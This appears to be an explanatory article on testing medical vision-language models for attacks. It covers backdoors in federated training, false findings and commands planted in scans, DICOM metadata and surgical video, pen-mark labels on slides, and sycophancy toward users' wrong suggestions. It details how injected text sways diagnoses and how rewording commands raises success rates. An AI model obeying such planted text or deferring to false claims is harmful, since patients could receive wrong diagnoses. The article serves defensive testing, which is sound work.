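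The team also tested whether an outsider could get at the scans. With a hospital's permission, they went in at night after cleaners had opened the doors and hid a small computer between the CT scanner's workstation and the network. Installing it took 30 seconds, and they could control it from a waiting room about 20 metres away. They scanned a medical dummy and found that its images crossed the network unencrypted. Within ten minutes they also had the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff. The PACS supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, told them that encrypting this traffic was not common practice. The hidden computer could intercept every scan from that machine, including scans of real patients. The separate reading study used scans from a public collection. Together, the two tests covered most of the steps of a real attack, though at a single hospital and before 2020.

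Making a convincing fake has since become much easier. A study published in *Radiology* in March 2026 tested whether 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries could spot fake X-rays, according to AuntMinnie's *Can you spot a ‘deepfake’ x-ray?* GPT-4o generated some of the X-rays. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) reports that only seven of the 17 spotted the fakes when they did not know the study's purpose. Multimodal language models also struggled to tell fake X-rays from real ones, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). The study's lead author, Mickael Tordjman, expects synthetic CT and MRI scans next. Inventing a plausible X-ray is still easier than altering one patient's CT so that it matches their earlier scans.

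### Attacks during training

An attacker who can add to the training data may not need to alter a patient's files until much later, if at all. In a backdoor attack, they add examples that pair a trigger, such as a small coloured square, with the answer they want. The model learns to give that answer whenever the trigger is present and otherwise behaves normally. For an image-text model, the attacker can use false captions instead of false labels, for example by contributing marked slides of adenocarcinoma with captions describing normal tissue. A hospital's tests would not reveal the backdoor unless one of the test images happened to contain the mark.

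Federated learning makes the training examples harder to inspect. Several hospitals train a shared model by exchanging parameter updates while keeping patient data on site. This protects privacy, but no hospital can check what the others trained on.

In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) simulated five hospitals training a shared classifier on top of CLIP's fixed image encoder. They used public datasets of bowel-tissue, organ CT and kidney-cell images, and compared four ways of combining the hospitals' updates. The paper calls the resulting models VLMs, but they are contrastive models that choose a label and cannot write an answer.

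In its backdoor tests with FedAvg, which averages the hospitals' parameters, the trigger worked on 99.9% of bowel-tissue images that contained it. But accuracy on clean images fell from 85% to 19%, which any hospital would notice. With FedProx, which also keeps each hospital's update close to the shared model, the trigger worked on 51% of images at the weakest attack setting, while clean accuracy stayed at 76%. That backdoor is more concerning because ordinary accuracy tests would not have detected it.

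Most of the paper covers pixel attacks on the finished model. The weakest PGD attack cut FedAvg's accuracy from 90% to 77% on CT organs and from 85% to 38% on bowel tissue. Fime and colleagues attribute such losses to perturbations spreading from one hospital through the shared training. Their experiment does not show this, because they kept the encoder fixed and attacked the model after training. The ranking of the four training methods also changed when the team trained all of CLIP, so a buyer cannot judge a product's safety from its training method alone.

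For the tumour-board assistant, the practical step is to ask the supplier where the training data came from, who could add to it, and whether anyone has fine-tuned the model since its last test.

### Would an attacker bother?

Anyone who can alter a hospital's images has easier ways to do harm than attacking its AI. They could swap two patients' scans, delete one, change the written report or lock the whole system and demand a ransom. Fraud doesn't require an attack on AI either. *2 Talegaon doctors arrested for Rs 22 Lakh insurance scam* (De Sarkar, 2025) reports that police in Pune, India, arrested two doctors accused of submitting false insurance claims for at least 14 patients. A man in Shanghai used AI to forge medical documents and images and got 2,500 yuan out of two restaurants by claiming food poisoning, according to the AI-written summary in the OECD's *Man Uses AI to Forge Medical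 Documents for Restaurant Extortion in Shanghai* (2026). Neither case targeted clinical AI. There appears to be no documented case of anyone changing a real patient's diagnosis by attacking a clinical AI system.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety. Few hospitals use VLMs for diagnosis, and fewer still would save the exact input an investigator would need. VLMs also miss many tumours without interference, so a successful attack could easily pass for an ordinary error.

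Many possible attackers have legitimate control over an input. A dermatologist who photographs a mole for an insurer, or a company that submits scans from its own trial, can alter the images without breaking into anything. Finlayson and colleagues made this point in 2018, and it also applies to the clinic that sends the patient's CT to the tumour board.

Cruder methods also leave traces. An audit exposed the alleged fraud in Pune by finding the same X-rays in different patients' claims. Many medical images are nearly as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could detect a swapped scan by comparing it with the patient's earlier ones. A perturbed image of the right patient would pass that check. In the CT-GAN study, a radiologist who knew that some scans were fake identified all ten with simple pasted-in tumours, but also called three of ten real scans fake.

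Still, the objection is largely right about invisible pixel changes made by someone who already controls the archive. A radiologist who reads the altered CT will still see the tumour, so this attacker would do better to remove the tumour from the image and deceive both the radiologist and the model. Invisible changes become worthwhile where people act on the model's output without reading the image themselves, as in automated screening or claims checks. Planted text is a more plausible threat to a tumour board because it takes little skill, it can come from outside, and one false passage in the guideline library could affect every patient for whom the system retrieves it.

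### Writing the threats down

Each threat can then go into one row with its four parts, the most plausible first. For the tumour-board assistant, the list might begin like this:

| Who | Can alter | Knows | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone handling the outside clinic's disc | CT pixels and headers | That the hospital uses a VLM | "No metastasis" |
| A contributor to the guideline library | Retrieved passages | How the library selects passages | A particular drug recommended |
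| An employee of a trial sponsor | Scans taken after treatment | The public model that the product derives from | A smaller tumour |
| An insider with access to reports | The pathology report | What the assistant normally writes | A false metastasis |

The "knows" column determines whether a test should be white-box, black-box or a transfer attack. In a transfer attack from *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) computed pixel changes on MedGemma, an open medical VLM from Google, and tried them on other medical and proprietary models. If the vendor says its product is based on a public model, the tester should assume that an attacker can download that model. If the vendor won't say, a transfer attack from several public encoders is a reasonable substitute.

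The document should also state what it leaves out. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes a user who tricks a hospital's model into listing every patient with HIV. The tumour-board assistant might be vulnerable to the same attack, but checking for it requires a privacy test, with different inputs and a different measure of success.

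## Testing for words planted in images and file metadata

Planted words are the easiest attack to test. The tester needs an image editor and permission to submit files, but no access to the model's parameters. They add false words to one input, ask the usual clinical question and compare the answer with the one for the original file. For the tumour-board assistant, they could take a liver CT showing a biopsy-proven metastasis and add a line of text denying it. Most of the work goes into the comparison runs, because the model might have missed the tumour even without the added text, or changed its answer when given the same file twice.

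The table sets out the runs for such a scan. For a healthy patient, the planted text would assert a tumour instead.

| Run | What the tester adds | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, repeated | Nothing | Ordinary random variation |
| Neutral text | Harmless words of the same size, in the same place | Any added marks disturb the model |
| Typed text | A false finding in the prompt | The model trusts typed text over the scan |
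| Text in the scan | The same finding in the image | The model follows text that a filter on typed words never checks |
| Text in an earlier image | The same finding in the image sent before | Text carries over from one image to the next |
| Metadata | The same finding in the file's header | The software passes header fields to the model |
| Instruction | An order to report a healthy liver, by any of these routes | The model obeys commands from the patient's files |

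### The clean run

A tester should begin with unaltered images whose diagnoses have been confirmed by biopsy or another reliable method. Clusmann and colleagues used images from 18 cancer patients, three for each of six imaging types. They asked each model to describe the image using a fixed template and kept only the models that identified the organ at least half the time. Claude 3 Opus identified it 59% of the time, Reka Core 74%, GPT-4o 79% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 80%. Gemini 1.5 was excluded because its safeguards blocked radiology images.

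That entry test is too lenient for a diagnostic product, since a model can recognise a liver and still miss the tumour in it. The template also caused some models to mark the liver as absent in one field and then describe a liver lesion in another. It is better to test for the lesion itself, in the output format the product uses.

Overall accuracy can hide a serious weakness at this stage. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* tested three chatbots in April 2026 on 52 magnified skin images, half invasive melanomas and half benign moles, all confirmed under the microscope. Each chatbot received every image three times through its public website and had to answer "benign" or "malignant". The last two columns below use the majority of the three answers.

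| Model | Accuracy over all answers | Melanomas recognised | Moles recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62% | 16 of 26 | 17 of 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 4 of 26 | 26 of 26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 10 of 26 | 20 of 26 |

Guessing would score 50%. Without an attack, Gemini called nearly every image benign and caught only four melanomas. The evidence that planted text can make Gemini miss a melanoma therefore comes from those four images, although the headline figure covers 52.

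The test set also needs healthy cases, to measure false alarms. The study by Clusmann and colleagues could not measure them because all its images showed cancer. The brain MRI study by Akbasli and colleagues did include tumour-free patients. Its ten models had a median specificity of 0.59 before any attack, which means a typical model reported a tumour in about two fifths of these patients. Any false-alarm rate under attack has to be compared with the rate before the attack.

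If testers attack only the images that the system read correctly in every clean run, each changed answer is easy to interpret. But this excludes the small and faint tumours, where false text may work best. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting results for both the full set and the correctly read subset.

### Typed text, the scan and the image before it

Testers can compare typed text, images and file metadata by using the same words in each. Typed text is a useful baseline because the model certainly receives it in readable form. If the words change the diagnosis when typed but not when placed in the image, the model either couldn't read them in the image or gave them less weight there.

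False typed text can greatly reduce accuracy on its own. Restrepo and colleagues paired chest X-rays with the clinical histories of patients who had the opposite diagnosis. Accuracy fell to between 17% and 34% across all the models they tested, which is worse than guessing, while swapping the image did less harm.

Clusmann and colleagues planted an instruction to name the organ but describe it as healthy. They placed it in the typed prompt, the image under discussion or the image sent before it. They planned 18 clean and 54 altered inputs per model, each submitted three times. The table gives the share of answers that failed to report the cancer.

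| Model and version date | Missed, clean | Missed, with planted text | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core (May 2024) | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The attack success rate here is the miss rate with planted text minus the miss rate on clean images, though other studies calculate it differently. (The figure for Claude 3 Opus is two points lower than this subtraction gives.) GPT-4o missed fewer cancers than Claude 3 Opus on clean images but more with planted text, so a buyer who compared only accuracy on clean images would have picked the more vulnerable model.

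The average success rate ranged from 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61% for stained tissue. Each imaging type had only three patients, so one patient can move a model's rate by 33 points, and the ranking of imaging types should carry little weight. The study shows that the attack can work on very different kinds of images.

Clusmann and colleagues suggest that text in the preceding image did less harm because the model tends to write out the hidden instruction when it describes that image, which exposes the instruction to the model's safeguards. A tester can check this explanation by seeing whether the model's first answer repeats the instruction. Testing with text in the preceding image matters for the tumour-board assistant because the CT and the biopsy slide share one conversation, so text on the CT could affect how the model describes the slide.

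Some products run text-recognition software on an image and add the transcript to the prompt. This turns words planted in the scan into typed text, which a model may be much more likely to obey. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted commands in ordinary, non-medical documents. When Qwen3-VL-8B received the pages as images, it followed 1% of the commands to add a marker to its answer or change the answer's format, compared with 42% when it received machine transcripts of the same pages. Recognition errors in the transcripts mostly affected how exactly the model reproduced the attacker's text. Testers therefore need to know whether a product uses text recognition, and should submit the altered image through the whole product, not only to the underlying model.

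### How metadata can reach the model

*AI in Dermato-Oncology* tested the effect of planting a single word, always the opposite of the true diagnosis, in a corner of the image, in the file's metadata or in both. The word in the metadata alone cut accuracy to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 and to 0.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The visible word had almost the same effect, cutting accuracy to 0% for Gemini and Claude and to 1.9% for GPT-5.4.

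Words in a metadata field can affect the answer only if software copies them into the prompt or the model opens the file with a tool. The researchers used consumer websites and did not examine which fields those sites read, or at what stage. They claim only that changing the metadata changed the answers. That is a good reason to test for this weakness, but a hospital product built on the same models may not have it, because the product's own software determines what the model receives.

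Other leaks could produce the same pattern, such as a diagnosis in the file name or text left over from an earlier conversation. A tester can rule out both by giving every file a neutral name and starting a new conversation for every query.

To find out which header fields reach the model, the tester can put a different harmless code in each one, submit the file and search the logged request for the codes. If a code appears, a false diagnosis in that field is worth testing. If none appear, words planted in the header can't reach the model directly unless it can open the file itself. Asking the model what it received is a weaker check. When Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to copy typed passages containing a command to replace the answer, it followed the command instead in 89 of 90 cases.

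Some hospital software may deliberately pass header information to the model. *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* (2026) tests this with CT images and a typed summary of their DICOM header. In a quality-control task rather than a diagnostic one, models had to accept or refuse pairs of CT images, some with defects. The researchers compared the image alone, the header alone, the image with a correct header, and the image with a header that falsely reported the pair as complete. They placed the false header either in the same prompt as the image or in a second message after the model had answered, and this difference in order changed the models' decisions.

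The second message needs a control, because a model may change its answer just from being asked again. In one comparison, the researchers used a second message that only asked the model to confirm its decision. They also released logs with the time and model version of every call, so others can repeat the test after an update.

### Instructions and false findings

Planted text can contain a command or a false finding, and a test should cover both. A false finding can mislead a model without containing a command, so training the model to ignore commands in documents may not protect it.

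Clusmann and colleagues planted an instruction to ignore the pathology. When a model said it had ignored the pathology as instructed, they counted the answer as harmless, because a reader could tell that something was wrong. That is reasonable if a doctor reads the full answer, but a product might extract only the "pathologies: none" part and copy it into a summary, so it is safer to count such answers separately.

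The other medical studies mostly planted findings. Akbasli and colleagues planted radiology-report text, and the skin study planted only the diagnosis. A model in the skin study could also have copied the planted word without weighing it as evidence, because the word was one of the two answers the prompt allowed. A tester could distinguish copying from weighing evidence by planting the name of a particular benign condition instead of the answer word.

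The same point applies to the researchers' description of the attack as selective. The models also had to estimate the patient's age, sex, skin type and four other details, and average accuracy on these fields fell only from 45.9% to 44.3%. But the planted word contained no information about those fields, so there was little reason for the answers to change. The result does show that the rest of an answer can appear normal when the diagnosis is false.

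Liu and colleagues give the clearest evidence that a model can read a command without obeying it. They planted commands in 191 documents and gave the documents to six models as typed text or page images. On a subset of 90 documents, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correctly copied out 91% of the image commands to add a marker to its answer, but obeyed only 38%. GPT-5-nano copied out about half and obeyed none.

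Whether a model follows a planted command also depends on the kind of command. A command to replace the whole answer most closely resembles one to falsify a diagnosis. Across all 191 documents, Qwen3-VL-8B followed this command in 78% of page images, while the other five models did so in about 1% or fewer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite almost never replaced its answer, but it added the attacker's marker in 47% of cases. A test that only checks whether a model adds a harmless phrase could therefore overstate or understate the risk that it would change a diagnosis.

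Liu and colleagues found that commands were less effective when placed in images, which seems to contradict the finding by Lee and colleagues that several models follow text more readily in an image than when typed. Both findings could hold if models have become less likely to follow commands in images but still rely on facts stated there. This is only a possible explanation, because the studies used different models, and Liu and colleagues told theirs that the documents were untrusted.

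A model that resists one wording of a planted command may still follow another. Liu and colleagues ranked 16 versions of each command on one set of documents, then tried them in that order on another set. With a single attempt, Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate for added markers was 37 percentage points lower for images than for typed text. With up to eight attempts, the gap was 3 points. Testers should choose several wordings before the test begins, then report how often each one worked and how often at least one did.

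### Size, contrast and duration

Testing with large, clear text first shows whether the model will follow planted words at all. If that text has no effect, there is little reason to try hiding it. Otherwise, fainter and smaller versions show whether an attack could also escape a clinician's notice.

Clusmann and colleagues compared large, high-contrast text with dark grey text on black and with very small text. The less visible text was no less effective against GPT-4o and Reka Core. With low contrast, the miss rate fell from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Claude 3 Opus missed 35% of cancers with no planted text, and faint text is unlikely to have improved its diagnoses. The gap between 35% and 14% probably reflects chance in a small sample, and it gives an idea of how much the miss rate can vary without any attack.

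In the study by Akbasli and colleagues, visible report text had a median success rate of 97%, compared with 57% for text that reviewers could not perceive. The hidden text still raised the median false-alarm rate to 84%. Chance is a much smaller concern with 600 MRI studies than with 18 images. But Akbasli and colleagues made 27,000 calls across ten models, 600 MRI studies and five conditions, which is slightly less than one call per combination, so they could not measure how much the answers varied between repeated queries for every combination.

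A negative result may only mean that the text became unreadable when the software shrank the image. If the letters are h pixels tall in an image N pixels wide, and the model receives a version M pixels wide, their height becomes

h′ = h × M / N

Letters 40 pixels tall on a mammogram 3,000 pixels wide shrink to 4.5 pixels when the software reduces the image to a width of 336. If the software first crops the image to a region 1,000 pixels wide, the letters end up 13 pixels tall.

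Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, wrote false diagnoses on photographs of skin lesions and measured how far letters of different sizes moved the image vector in the direction of the text's meaning. The effect rose steeply as letters grew from 6 to 10 pixels tall at the encoder's input, then levelled off. All three encoders were of the CLIP type and received images of 224 by 224 pixels. Newer VLMs often accept larger images, so this range is only a rough guide. Testers should therefore record the height of the letters in the copy that the model receives, and ask the model in a separate conversation to transcribe them.

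Paul and colleagues also tested neutral text, a control that most of these tests lack. It matched the false diagnosis in size, position, contrast and number of characters. On one encoder, the false diagnosis scored 0.37 on their measure and the neutral text scored 0.04, indistinguishable from zero, so the meaning of the words mattered, not just the presence of marks. They did not report this control for the final diagnoses. Averaged over Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-Med-7B, faint text on the lesion cut the balanced accuracy of those diagnoses (the mean of the accuracies for cancer and non-cancer) from 0.74 to 0.38, while blur and compression lowered it only to 0.66. A true label would be another control, and it belongs with the tests for accidental misdirection.

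In video, planted words can also vary in how long they stay on screen. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) used 100 short clips from operations and colonoscopies to test eight tasks, including detecting polyps and bleeding, finding a needle left in the abdomen and grading a surgeon's skill. They placed a false finding in a corner of the picture, styled as the output of an automatic detection system. In February 2026 they submitted every version of the clips three times to four models, the newest from June 2025. The table gives accuracy over all tasks.

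| False text | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini-high | Qwen 2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 80% | 65% | 70% |
| First frame only | 61% | 71% | 44% | 39% |
| Last frame only | 57% | 73% | 39% | 59% |
| First half of the clip | 29% | 54% | 30% | 26% |
| Whole clip | 22% | 50% | 24% | 16% |
| Typed in the prompt | 26% | 45% | 21% | 21% |

Most clips lasted 30 seconds at 25 frames per second, or about 750 frames, and changing one frame lowered every model's accuracy. Many systems analyse only a sample of frames, so the altered frame's position may matter partly because the software is more likely to select frames at some positions than at others. The same question applies to CT scans, where a product may send the model dozens of slices. The tester could run separate tests with text planted in one slice, half the slices and all of them, and log which slices the model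 received.

The team also disguised the text as an equipment readout or shrank it to a fifth of its size and coloured it red. On ten clips with visible bleeding, o4-mini-high was right 80% of the time without planted text, 50% with either the standard overlay or the fake readout, and 73% with the small red text. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 100% of the time without planted text, 77% with the standard overlay, 93% with the fake readout and 87% with the small red text. The disguises weakened the attack in most cases but rarely made it harmless, and operating theatre staff would have little reason to question an extra line among the readouts.

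### Repeated queries, confidence and written reasoning

VLM output is partly random, so a model's answers to the clean and altered versions of an input can differ by chance. In the skin study, the answers to three identical clean queries disagreed for 15% to 25% of lesions, depending on the model. A tester who queried each version once could mistake some of this variation for a successful attack. Three queries per version is a sensible minimum, and Clusmann, Zhang and the skin researchers all used three. Repeating queries does not enlarge the patient sample, so 54 answers about 18 people are still a sample of 18.

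With planted words, the answers barely varied. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.37–0.69 to at least 0.97. All three answers were the same in 98% to 100% of cases. A user who repeats the question to check the answer would therefore get the same wrong diagnosis, and software that accepts answers because they are stable would accept it too.

The models' stated confidence was no help either. Averaged over the three kinds of attack, it rose by 0.5 points out of 100 for Claude Opus 4.7, 1.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6.3 for GPT-5.4, while accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points.

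To test whether written reasoning reveals more than the verdict alone, Zhang and colleagues told the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before deciding whether the clip showed bleeding. Both Gemini models got every step right on the ten clean clips with bleeding. With false text throughout the clip, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 73% to 90% across the steps and 77% on the final verdict. For o4-mini-high, accuracy fell from 73% to 37% on both flow and the final verdict. Accuracy fell less for colour than for flow and quantity.

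The researchers conclude that the attack disrupts perception and does not merely override the final decision. Errors did appear in the earlier steps, but the overlay was in the video before the model wrote anything, so the model could have adopted the false verdict at the outset and then described the blood to match it. A model's written reasoning may not accurately record how it reached its answer. An experiment would have to examine the model's internal vectors to tell the two explanations apart.

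Asking for reasoning did not reliably protect the models. Under the same attack, it raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. The reasoning prompt also contained worked examples, so these differences may not come from the reasoning alone. Ten clips are also too few to say much about either model. Reasoning is worth saving during tests mainly because it sometimes includes a reference to the planted text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output occasionally included a warning that the overlay did not match the video.

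### Have newer models become harder to fool?

The surgical study offers the best comparison because it gave two generations of Gemini the same test. With false text throughout the clip, accuracy fell by 52 percentage points from 74% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and by 30 points from 80% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model also did better with every other kind of planted text. In the oncology study, however, planted text increased the miss rate slightly more for the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet than for Claude 3 Opus, although Sonnet still missed fewer cancers under attack. The two Claude models also come from different tiers of Anthropic's range, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a newer generation.

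The three chatbots in the skin study, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, are newer than any model in the oncology or surgical study, yet they did worse. They lost practically all their correct answers when one word was planted. This doesn't show that models have become easier to fool since 2024, because the tests differed. The skin study planted a finding, while the 2025 oncology study planted an instruction. The skin models also had to choose between two answers, and their clean accuracy was not far above chance, so they had little evidence from the image to weigh against the planted word. That word was wrong for every patient, which requires an attacker who already knows each diagnosis, so the researchers describe their result as an upper bound.

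There is some sign that models are getting better at resisting planted commands. In the study by Liu and colleagues, Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, carried out none of the commands planted in page images and at most 5% of the typed ones. That study was not medical and did not test whether the model would accept a false diagnosis. No published study appears to have tested how planted words affect diagnosis by the large models released since mid-2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

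A fair comparison would give the old and new versions the same scans, wording and output format. Both versions would also need to read enough of the unaltered cases correctly. Developers withdraw old models, so a hospital that wants to compare versions has to save the altered files and the old version's answers before the update.

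## Testing for labels and clinical context that mislead by accident

A test should also cover incidental injections, where nobody means harm. For example, a pathologist might write a tumour stage on a slide, a clerk might attach another patient's history, or a doctor might mention a suspected diagnosis in the question. These probably happen far more often than attacks, and a defence against attacks may not stop them. A filter that searches for suspicious instructions is unlikely to block "pT2", a standard abbreviation for a tumour stage.

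### Pen marks on pathology slides

Pathologists often write on glass slides to outline a tumour, count affected lymph nodes or leave a note for later genetic testing. When the laboratory scans the slide, the ink becomes part of the image. *A pen mark is all you need* (Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, preprint December 2024, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) screened 3,795 slides from nine cohorts of The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public research collection, and found pen marks on an average of 11.6%. The share ranged from 0.9% in ovarian cancer to 32.8% in prostate cancer. In five German pathology institutes, 18.1% of slides had marks. The German figure is the better guide to routine work, since someone may have cleaned or cropped the TCGA slides before uploading them. About two thirds of the marked German slides, or roughly 12% of all the German slides, had readable text.

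The team then made three versions of slide images from 72 cases, with a true label, a false label and no label. For 42 cases, the label was computer-generated handwriting in the blank area beside the tissue, giving the stage of a bowel cancer, the number of lymph nodes containing breast cancer or the mutation in a thyroid cancer. For the other 30, all prostate or ovarian cancers, the label was the watermark of an invented prostate or ovarian cancer centre, and the team asked where the tumour came from.

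Claude 3 Opus (February 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) and GPT-4o (May 2024) each received every version three times, giving 1,944 answers. The team then repeated the test with an instruction to ignore labels, bringing the total to 3,888 answers. The instruction did not help, and the table gives accuracy without it. The figures for slides with no handwriting are averages over the three tasks, weighted by the number of cases.

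| Model | No handwriting | True | False | No watermark | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 44% | 100% | 0% | 30% | 90% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 100% | 0% | 43% | 90% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 84% | 0% | 18% | 100% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the thyroid mutation on 93% of unlabelled slides but on none with a false label, so poor image recognition does not fully explain these results.

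Each task had only 13 to 30 cases. Each handwritten label also gave an answer in the form the question asked for, which makes copying easy. Real notes are often less direct, for example a case number or a circle around some tissue. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer models. The nearest equivalent is the skin study, in which one wrong word misled Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 almost every time.

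### Why the test needs true labels too

If a tester used only true labels, these models would seem excellent. With only false labels, the tester could not tell whether the models had copied the label or whether the extra marks had confused them. Using both makes it possible to estimate how often a model copies. Suppose it copies the label in a share r of cases and otherwise answers as it would without one, with accuracy a. Then

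accuracy with true labels = r + (1 − r)a

accuracy with false labels = (1 − r)a

and the difference between the two is r. For the watermarks, this gives 81% for Claude 3 Opus, 83% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 100% for GPT-4o. The formula fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet well: with r = 83% and a = 43%, it predicts 7% accuracy with a false watermark, which is what the team found. It fits GPT-4o's handwriting results less well. The model got 16% of cases wrong even with the true label, so it may have misread some of the writing.

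Copying can also inflate benchmark scores. If a share m of the test images carry a label that gives away the correct answer, measured accuracy rises to

a + m · r(1 − a)

If 12% of the slides showed the answer in readable text, a model that always copied it and was right half the time on the other slides would score 56% instead of 50%. For the German slides, 56% is an upper limit, because much of the readable text would not answer the question.

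Such leaks occur in published benchmarks, though other shortcuts appear to matter more. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined six sets of exam-style questions about medical images and found 65 cases in which text in the image could reveal or strongly narrow the answer. Arrows, circles and other overlays were far more common. When the team removed them from 200 images, accuracy fell by 3 to 4 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and two Qwen3.5 models, but hardly at all for some others. The typed question was a bigger shortcut, as average accuracy across 13 configurations of open models was 63% with all the information and 54% without the image.

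A buyer should therefore ask whether the vendor removed labels from its test images, and how well the model scores without the image. Hospitals can run their own tests by masking the marks on real slides to create the unlabelled version, then adding true and false labels in the same place.

### Wrong and irrelevant history

A wrong history can act like a false label. Besides swapping the text that came with chest X-rays, Restrepo and colleagues ran a test in which they kept the text and replaced the X-ray with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still gave the answer that matched the text 82% of the time. Both models were 83% accurate from the text alone, so a model that ignored the image would have matched the text 83% of the time. With the text swapped instead, such a model would score 17%, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 18% and 17%.

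Following the text was reasonable, since the two models were right only 67% and 68% of the time from the image alone. The study also favored text because its correct answers came from labels that software extracts from written radiology reports.

The study also reports the negative flip rate, the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. This rate shows losses that average accuracy hides when other answers improve. The published rate for Gemini 3 Pro with swapped text is 66%, but its accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so at least 80% of its correct answers became wrong. The published figure would make sense as a share of all cases, so testers should state which denominator they use.

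Old reports can also lower a model's accuracy. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five invented reports of earlier scans, such as a brain MRI or a knee X-ray. With all five, accuracy fell from 79% to 66% for LLaVA 1.5 and from 85% to 71% for MedGemma 1.5, but only from 86% to 84% for GPT-5 and from 86% to 85% for Gemini 3 Pro. One of the five was a contradictory report of an earlier chest X-ray. A doctor would consider that report relevant, so a tester should add it separately.

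Recording which wrong answer the model gives, as well as whether its answer changes, can help show whether it copied the misleading context. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) paired the same chest X-ray with reliable and misleading context, either as text or as images, such as an earlier X-ray. When misleading text changed an answer, the new answer matched the text 75% of the time, compared with 18% for misleading images. Most changes after a misleading image therefore look more like general confusion than copying.

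Even genuine context can cause errors. In *Trick-or-Treat* (2026), adding a real X-ray to a synthetic clinical photograph could make three frontier VLMs report more nonexistent abnormalities in the photograph. For the tumour-board assistant, a tester could ask about the biopsy slide with and without the CT and check whether findings from one appear in the description of the other.

### Agreeing with the user

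Sycophancy is when a model agrees with a user's stated view instead of following the evidence. It is harder to block than a misleading document because developers can't sensibly instruct a model to treat the doctor as unreliable, as they can with documents.

In *EchoBench*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 24 models about 2,122 medical images and added a wrong suggestion from a patient, medical student or doctor. The sycophancy rate, the share of answers that matched the suggestion, was 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 58% for GPT-4o and 59% for GPT-4.1. The rates rose to 65%, 81% and 82% on questions from laboratory medicine and pathology.

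These rates probably overstate the problem. The team kept only suggestions that had worked in preliminary trials, and the rates include wrong answers the model would have given anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was wrong on 43% of the questions without any suggestion. A tester should therefore also run each question without the suggestion and subtract the share of answers that already match the suggested one.

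A later benchmark, *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, 2026), also found that false suggestions often mislead models, though mostly older or smaller ones. Ten models averaged 51% on ordinary questions and 16% on questions containing an explicit false claim. Qwen3-VL-8B scored highest on the questions with false claims, at 38%, and GPT-4o scored 34%. But Qwen3-VL-8B handled 92% of questions correctly when the false assumption was only implied, so a model's score on one kind of misleading question is a poor guide to its score on the other.

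Medical training may not help either. In EchoBench, LLaVA-Med v1.5 followed 99% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 55% for the general-purpose LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Some medical models in that study also failed to follow basic instructions, and MedDr, which had better training data, followed far fewer of the wrong suggestions, at 58%. EKFZ for Digital Health, the institute behind the pen-mark study, presumes in *Potential weakness of popular AI models* that models trained on pathology images would be less prone to error. Neither benchmark shows whether this is true of a specialised pathology model, so its vendor should show results from the three-way test.

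#### Does it matter who makes the claim?

Yuan and colleagues concluded that models defer to authority, but the suggestions they gave the models differed in wording as well as in source. GPT-4.1 followed a patient citing the internet more often (63% of the time) than an overconfident doctor (50%).

Bhowal, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested whether the stated source of a text affects a model's answer. They took the model's own reasoning about a radiology image and had GPT-4o-mini change one clinical detail, such as whether an abnormality was present. They then gave the altered text back to the model, keeping the words identical and changing only the stated source. The table shows how often the model's answer changed.

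| Stated source of the same text | LLaVA-Med v1.5 | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier finding | 18% | 46% |
| "Evidence", with no author | 38% | 47% |
| A senior radiologist | 27% | 46% |
| A medical student | 25% | 43% |

The senior radiologist had only a slight advantage over the student, and for LLaVA-Med the difference could be due to chance. Rewording the text without changing its clinical meaning altered less than 3% of answers, so most of the effect came from the changed detail. Both models are small and open, and larger ones may respond more to rank.

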